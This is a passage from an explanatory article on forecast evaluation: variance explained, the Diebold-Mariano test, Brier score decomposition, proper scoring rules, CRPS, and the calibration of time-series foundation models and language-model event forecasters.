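In *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, Li (2017) simulated outputs with a known straight-line relationship to the targets. He compared R with the "variance explained", the coefficient of determination for cases outside the training data, as a percentage. In one simulation, the line always passed through the mean and there was no noise. As the slope fell from 1 to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the variance explained fell from 100% to 99%, 84% and 51%, while R stayed at 1.

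Adding noise made R more misleading in one respect, because R could then rise while the variance explained fell. When the slope increased from 1 to 1.2, R rose from 0.970 to 0.979 because the noise stayed the same size while the outputs spread out, but the variance explained fell to 86%. The variance explained peaked at 92.9% at a slope of 0.95 instead of 1, which can happen by chance with only 30 random noise values.

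Li recommends the variance explained together with Legates and McCabe's version, which uses absolute errors, and suggests repeating the cross-validation about 100 times to average out the effect of random splits. This is sound advice for a single data set. But the variance explained depends on the variance of the data in the sense that matters to a forecaster, since the 2-degree forecast explains 94% of the variance over a year and 36% in July. Li says it doesn't, and therefore presents it as a universal tool for comparing models of any variable in any discipline.

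### Testing whether two forecasts differ

Whichever measure a researcher chooses, a small difference between two forecasts may be due to luck. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, starts with the difference in loss for each case, $d_i$. This could be the squared error of one forecast minus the squared error of the other. If the two are equally accurate in the long run, the differences should average about zero. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

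$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)}}$$

Here $h$ is the forecast horizon, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ steps later. The sum accounts for the overlap between forecasts made several steps ahead. Two 12-month forecasts made a month apart share 11 months of unforeseen events, so their errors are related and provide less independent evidence than two forecasts that don't overlap. In a long test the statistic is roughly normally distributed, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

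The third temperature forecast from earlier (12, 11, 15, 17 and 20 degrees) had an MSE of 2.2, against 0.8 for B. Their squared errors on the five days differ by 3, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The mean difference is 1.4, with a standard error of 0.78, so the statistic is 1.8. The difference is therefore not significant, even though one MSE is nearly three times the other, and five cases are too few to trust the normal approximation.

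The test works with any measure that is an average over cases. Comparing two R values needs a different method, because a single case has no correlation to average. Relative errors also fit the test badly, because it needs a stable average and, as Hyndman and Koehler note, these errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance. In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) found that MASE fits the test and several other criteria don't, and counted this as an argument for MASE.

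### What current benchmarks use

MASE was rare in the demand-forecasting papers that Robus and colleagues reviewed, but it is now common in benchmarks for general-purpose time-series models. GIFT-Eval, which Salesforce released in 2024, ranks models by MASE and by a score for probability forecasts. Amazon's fev-bench, from 2025, uses a scaled score for probability forecasts as its main measure and also reports MASE. Neither ranks models by R. Both benchmarks mix series such as electricity use, retail sales and web traffic, so they need measures that work across different units and with zero values.

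Both benchmarks also divide each model's error by that of a seasonal no-change forecast and combine the ratios with a geometric mean, as Armstrong and Collopy did for their relative errors. If a model has half the no-change forecast's error on one data set and twice its error on another, the ordinary average of the ratios is 1.25, which makes the model look worse. Dividing the other way round also gives 1.25, which makes the no-change forecast look worse. The geometric mean is 1 either way.

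The seasonal reference is reasonable for electricity but, as with the Bitcoin forecasts, weak for prices. If a series is a random walk and the "season" is five days, the seasonal forecast has about $\sqrt 5$ times the error of plain persistence. A model that only repeats the last value would then score about 0.45, which looks like a large improvement. Anyone using these rankings to choose a model for prices should check whether they include plain persistence.

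### What to report

For a paper that forecasts one series, or a few, a short set of numbers from the test data is enough:

1. The mean and standard deviation of the outputs and of the targets. These show bias and scale, and how much there was to forecast.
2. R, which adds the amount of scatter around a straight line.
3. RMSE if the forecast is meant to be a mean, or MAE if it is meant to be a median. This gives the size of the error in units that the user understands.
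4. The same error for persistence and, if the series is seasonal, for the seasonal average or last season's value. Without these a reader can't judge whether the network was worth training.
5. A Diebold-Mariano test against the best of those simple forecasts, because a small lead may be luck.

A reader can calculate most of the other squared-error measures from the first two items together. Legates and McCabe listed the means, standard deviations and R for the van Bavel evapotranspiration formula. Putting these values into the decomposition of the MSE gives an RMSE of 14 mm, the same as they reported. The same values give a concordance coefficient of 0.92 and a Kling-Gupta efficiency of 0.88, neither of which they published. Neither R nor RMSE alone would be enough for these calculations. MAE can't be calculated this way, so authors who need it have to report it.

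In their reply in *A Commentary on Error Measures* (1992), Collopy and Armstrong answered "probably not" when asked whether a richer set of measures would improve the selection of forecasting methods. This is an argument for reporting fewer measures, and Robus and colleagues argue for a single one. Both arguments suit a forecaster who has to pick one method better than the readers of a paper, who often can't get the forecasts to calculate other measures.

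## Measures for probability forecasts and their calibration

A forecaster can also state how likely an outcome is, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the output is the probability, and the target is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Forecasters call the mean squared error of such forecasts the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950.

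Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the other half, and it rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively. The standard deviation is 0.3 for the forecasts and 0.5 for the outcomes, and their covariance is 0.09. R is therefore 0.09/(0.3 × 0.5), or 0.6, and the Brier score is 0.16. The table shows the results when the forecaster sorts the days in the same way but states different probabilities. Its last three columns split the Brier score into the parts explained below.

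| Stated chance of rain | R | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 45% or 55% | 0.6 | 0.2225 | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | undefined | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

R stays at 0.6 because replacing 20 and 80 with any other two numbers in the same order only shifts and rescales the forecasts. The change still matters to anyone who acts on them. A wedding planner who rents a tent whenever the chance of rain is above 60% would never rent one on the 45/55 forecasts, even though it rains on four out of five of the days with a 55% forecast.

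### Calibration, sharpness and the reliability diagram

Probability forecasts are calibrated if the event happens in 20% of the cases where the forecast is 20%, and likewise for every other probability. Sharpness is the tendency to forecast probabilities near 0 or 1, and it depends only on the forecasts. The 0/100 forecasts are as sharp as possible but badly calibrated, while always forecasting 50% is calibrated but not sharp at all. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

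A reliability diagram shows calibration. To draw one, a forecaster groups the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of cases in each bin where the event happened against the forecast probability. Points for calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Points below it show that the forecast probabilities were too high, and points above it show that they were too low. Unlike MATLAB's regression plot, a reliability diagram has the forecast on the horizontal axis, so the diagonal is the right target even for an imperfect forecast.

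The 0/100 forecasts put one dot at 20% on the left edge and another at 80% on the right edge. A line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which usually indicates overconfidence. The 45/55 forecasts give a line much steeper than the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average vertical gap between the dots and the diagonal, with each dot weighted by its number of cases. The ECE is 0.20 for the 0/100 forecasts, 0.25 for the 45/55 forecasts, and 0 for the other two.

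### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Let $w_k$ be the share of cases with forecast $p_k$, and $q_k$ the share of those cases in which the event happened. The mean squared error within the group is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)\,p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the remaining steps. Averaging over the groups leads to

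$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

If $\bar t$ is the overall frequency of the event, the three parts are

$$\text{reliability}=\sum_k w_k(q_k-p_k)^2 \qquad \text{resolution}=\sum_k w_k(\bar t-q_k)^2 \qquad \text{uncertainty}=\bar t-\bar t^{\,2}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely. Uncertainty is the Brier score from always forecasting the event's overall frequency, and it does not depend on the forecasts being evaluated.

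Correlation reflects resolution. In the example, r squared is 0.36 and the uncertainty is 0.25, and their product, 0.09, equals the resolution. In general, r squared times the uncertainty cannot exceed the resolution, and the two are equal if the dots in the reliability diagram lie on a straight line. Correlation contains no information about reliability, the only component that changes across the first three rows of the table.

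In a reliability diagram, resolution depends on how far apart the dots are vertically. The first three forecasts have the same resolution, although their lines have slopes of 1, 0.6 and 6. The online guide *Forecast verification* can therefore mislead when it describes a flatter curve as a sign of lower resolution.

Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, splits the Brier score differently, into a mismatch in spread, a shortfall in correlation and a bias:

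$$\text{Brier}=(s_o-s_t)^2+2\,s_o s_t(1-R)+\text{bias}^2$$

This is the earlier formula for the MSE with its terms rearranged. Vieira concludes that forecasters should match the spread of the outcomes while keeping the correlation as high as possible, which is correct only for a perfect forecast. In the rain example, changing the forecasts from 20/80 to 0/100 matches the spread and reduces the first term from 0.04 to 0, but it raises the second from 0.12 to 0.20. With an R of 0.6, the MSE is lowest when the spread of the forecasts is 0.6 times that of the outcomes.

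Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is like R in that it doesn't measure calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking, and 0.8 for each of the first three rows of the table. Changing the forecasts without changing their order leaves the AUROC the same, so *Forecast verification* treats it as a measure of potential usefulness.

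### Why proper scoring rules are preferred

A scoring rule gives each forecast a score based on the forecast and the outcome. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives a worse expected score.

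The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ but states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)\,q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. Absolute error fails this test. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% expects an absolute error of 0.32 from saying so and 0.20 from saying 100%, so the measure rewards overconfidence.

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, doesn't reward honest forecasts either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. Forecasts of 60% and 100% both count as "yes" and have the same accuracy, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40. Similarly, an honest forecast gets the highest R that the forecaster's information allows, but so does every shifted or stretched version of it.

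The other widely used proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It averages 0.72 for the 20/80 forecasts, 0.92 for 45/55 and 1 for always saying 50%. For 0/100 it is infinite, because an outcome given zero probability occurred. The Brier score ranks 0/100 second and the logarithmic score ranks it last, so two proper rules can rank dishonest or mistaken forecasts differently even though both rank the honest one first.

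Proper scoring rules also have weaknesses. The average Brier score, for example, is a poor guide when the aim is to predict rare disasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the others has a Brier score of 0.125, compared with about 0.149 for a forecaster with no skill on either. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events who could sort the others into groups with chances of 28% and 72% would also score about 0.125.

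Wrongly recorded outcomes also give forecasters a reason to state probabilities they don't believe. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who is certain of an event gets the best expected score by stating 98%. The same paper recommends reporting the Brier score, a calibration measure and the logarithmic score together.

### Intervals, quantiles and the continuous ranked probability score

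A forecaster can state a range for a quantity such as temperature or demand. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time, and its coverage is the share of outcomes it actually contains. The usual 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile 90% of the time.

Coverage is easy to check, but uninformative intervals can achieve it. A forecaster's 80% intervals have perfect coverage if they run from -100 to 100 degrees on eight days out of ten and are certain to miss on the other two. Interval width also matters, and a proper score accounts for both width and coverage.

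For a single quantile, that score is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. If $q$ is the forecast for the quantile at level $\tau$ and $t$ is the outcome, the loss is

$$\tau\,(t-q)\ \text{ if } t\ge q, \qquad (1-\tau)(q-t)\ \text{ if } t<q$$

If the forecast 90% quantile is 20 degrees, the quantile loss is 0.2 for an outcome of 18 and 1.8 for an outcome of 22. The loss per degree is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high, so the forecaster minimizes the expected loss by choosing a value that the outcome exceeds one time in ten. At the 50% level, the loss is half the absolute error.

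The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. For every possible threshold $x$, the forecast implies a probability $F(x)$ that the outcome will be at or below $x$. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these thresholds:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{t\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

where $\mathbf 1\{t\le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. It is also twice the average quantile loss over all levels.

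Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 14 or 18 degrees with equal probability, and a forecaster reports those probabilities. If the outcome is 14, the forecast probability of a temperature at or below any threshold between 14 and 18 is 0.5, while the observed value is 1. The squared error is therefore 0.25 across a range of 4 degrees, which gives a CRPS of 1 degree. The CRPS is also 1 degree if the outcome is 18. The table compares this forecast with others for the same day.

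| Forecast | Average CRPS (degrees) |
|---|---|
| 14 or 18, equally likely | 1.0 |
| 15 or 17, equally likely | 1.5 |
| Exactly 16 | 2.0 |
| 10 or 22, equally likely | 3.0 |

All four forecasts have a mean of 16 degrees, so an R value computed from the means would be the same for all of them. Gneiting notes that the CRPS has the same units as the data and equals the absolute error for a single-value forecast, so it can be used to compare probability forecasts directly with single-value ones.

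### How well calibrated are time-series models?

Many of the general-purpose time-series networks that rank highly in current benchmarks produce quantiles or full distributions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on more than 450,000 forecasts from six data sets, including hourly product reviews, blood glucose readings and monthly patent counts. They compared these networks with ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, both fitted separately to each data set.

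The paper's main measure, probabilistic calibration error, takes the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, finds the share of outcomes below each one, and averages how far these shares are from the stated levels. It ranges from 0 to 0.5. The five general-purpose models mostly scored close to or below 0.05 and were better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS, whose intervals tended to be too wide. Every model was overconfident on the patent data.

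The general-purpose models that feed their forecasts back in as inputs, as a MATLAB network does in closed loop, also became overconfident over long horizons. This is partly because some of them feed back only a single central value and treat it as an observation.

Adler and colleagues also show why a good quantile loss doesn't prove good calibration. Quantile loss also rewards accuracy and sharpness, and on the glucose data it closely followed MASE and put ARIMA first, but calibration error did not. Quantile loss is still better for choosing a forecast, and calibration error helps diagnose problems with one.

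*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports less favourable results from a larger test, which covers 14 models on 55 data sets and settings from GIFT-Eval. It calculates the calibration error in three ways. The first pools all forecasts, the second treats each step ahead separately, and the third also checks whether a quantile is right both when the model forecasts high values and when it forecasts low ones. The table shows six of the models.

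| Model | Pooled | By step | By step and forecast level | Change in pooled error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 | -12% |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 | -16% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 | -40% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 | -51% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 | -62% |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 | -58% |

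Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes. For the best models the pooled error looks small, but pooling lets opposite errors cancel, so it hides problems much as it does with R. On one air pollution dataset, one of the Moirai models had a low pooled error, but when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile.

The third column somewhat overstates the problem because splitting the data more finely adds random error. For Chronos-2, the value rises by 0.031 from the second column to the third, and about 0.012 of that rise remains after correcting for this effect.

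The last column shows the effect of isotonic recalibration, which uses past forecasts to relabel the quantiles. For example, if outcomes fall below the stated 90% quantile only 80% of the time, the forecaster uses a higher quantile in its place. Fitted on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested on the later ones, this method raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic from 77% to 91%. Across all models, it cut the pooled error by 37%, the error by step by 19%, and the error by step and forecast level by 15%.

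A single recalibration can't do much better, because it moves every forecast in the same direction. If the intervals are too narrow for next week and too wide for tomorrow, correcting one makes the other worse. The result also depends on which forecasts are used to fit the recalibration. It cut the pooled error by 67% when the researchers fitted it on randomly chosen forecasts instead of the earliest ones, but a forecaster can't use cases from the future.

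### Language models that forecast events

Researchers also ask large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for the probability of real events. Yang and colleagues collected 1,367 events from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on outcomes, and compared the forecasts of 23 models with the probabilities implied by market prices. They left out forecasts made in the last three hours before an event's outcome was settled. The table shows the five models they highlight.

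| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The market had the worst calibration in the table but the second-best Brier score, which suggests that it separated likely from unlikely outcomes better than most of the models. The models' scores were, unsurprisingly, close to the market's, since their input included the market prices along with news reports.

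Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the question. On about 1,500 questions from the exchange Polymarket settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216, and a small Qwen model did worse, at 0.234. The newer Claude models were no better than the older ones, although three of the four had training data from after June 2025 and might have seen some of the answers. These scores are similar to those in the table above but are not comparable, because the questions are different.

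A biology study gives a clear example of good ranking with poor calibration. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of related experiments and asked how likely a held-back experiment was to support a hypothesis. Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses were supported. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores of 0.288 and 0.277 were worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

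The models' probabilities were too low on average, perhaps partly because the models had no information that the hypotheses were balanced. Telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but worsened their ranking of the hypotheses. Opus 5 had a resolution of 0.050, so perfect recalibration would have reduced its Brier score to about 0.20.

### What recalibration achieved for language models

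A common correction is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of √3, a forecast of 60% becomes 67% and one of 80% becomes 92%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) applied it to a system that combines several language model forecasts, and the system's Brier score on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A constant fitted on a different benchmark gave a smaller improvement, to 0.1104.

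*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same formula and constant to other forecasts, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The rain example shows how both results are possible. The formula lowers the Brier score of the overcautious 45/55 forecasts from 0.2225 to about 0.206, but raises that of the calibrated 20/80 forecasts from 0.16 to about 0.174.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), however, found that language models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. Before using a correction like this, a forecaster therefore has to check a reliability diagram for the model and type of question.

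More elaborate corrections can also improve the ranking. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a calibrator that learns from human forecasts as well as outcomes. The calibrator reduced the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.146 to 0.125 and raised its AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. The human forecasts had a Brier score of 0.061, so most of the gap between the model and the human forecasts remained.

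Developers can also train a model directly on a proper score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained this way had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model on 965 new questions. The model trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3, on the Brier score, which reduced its Brier score on the biology test from 0.334 to 0.193. They then trained a variant on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. This fits the main defence of R, that calibration is easier to fix than a lack of information. But in two cases out of three, the Brier score in the new area was worse than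 0.25, so forecasting 50% every time would have scored better.
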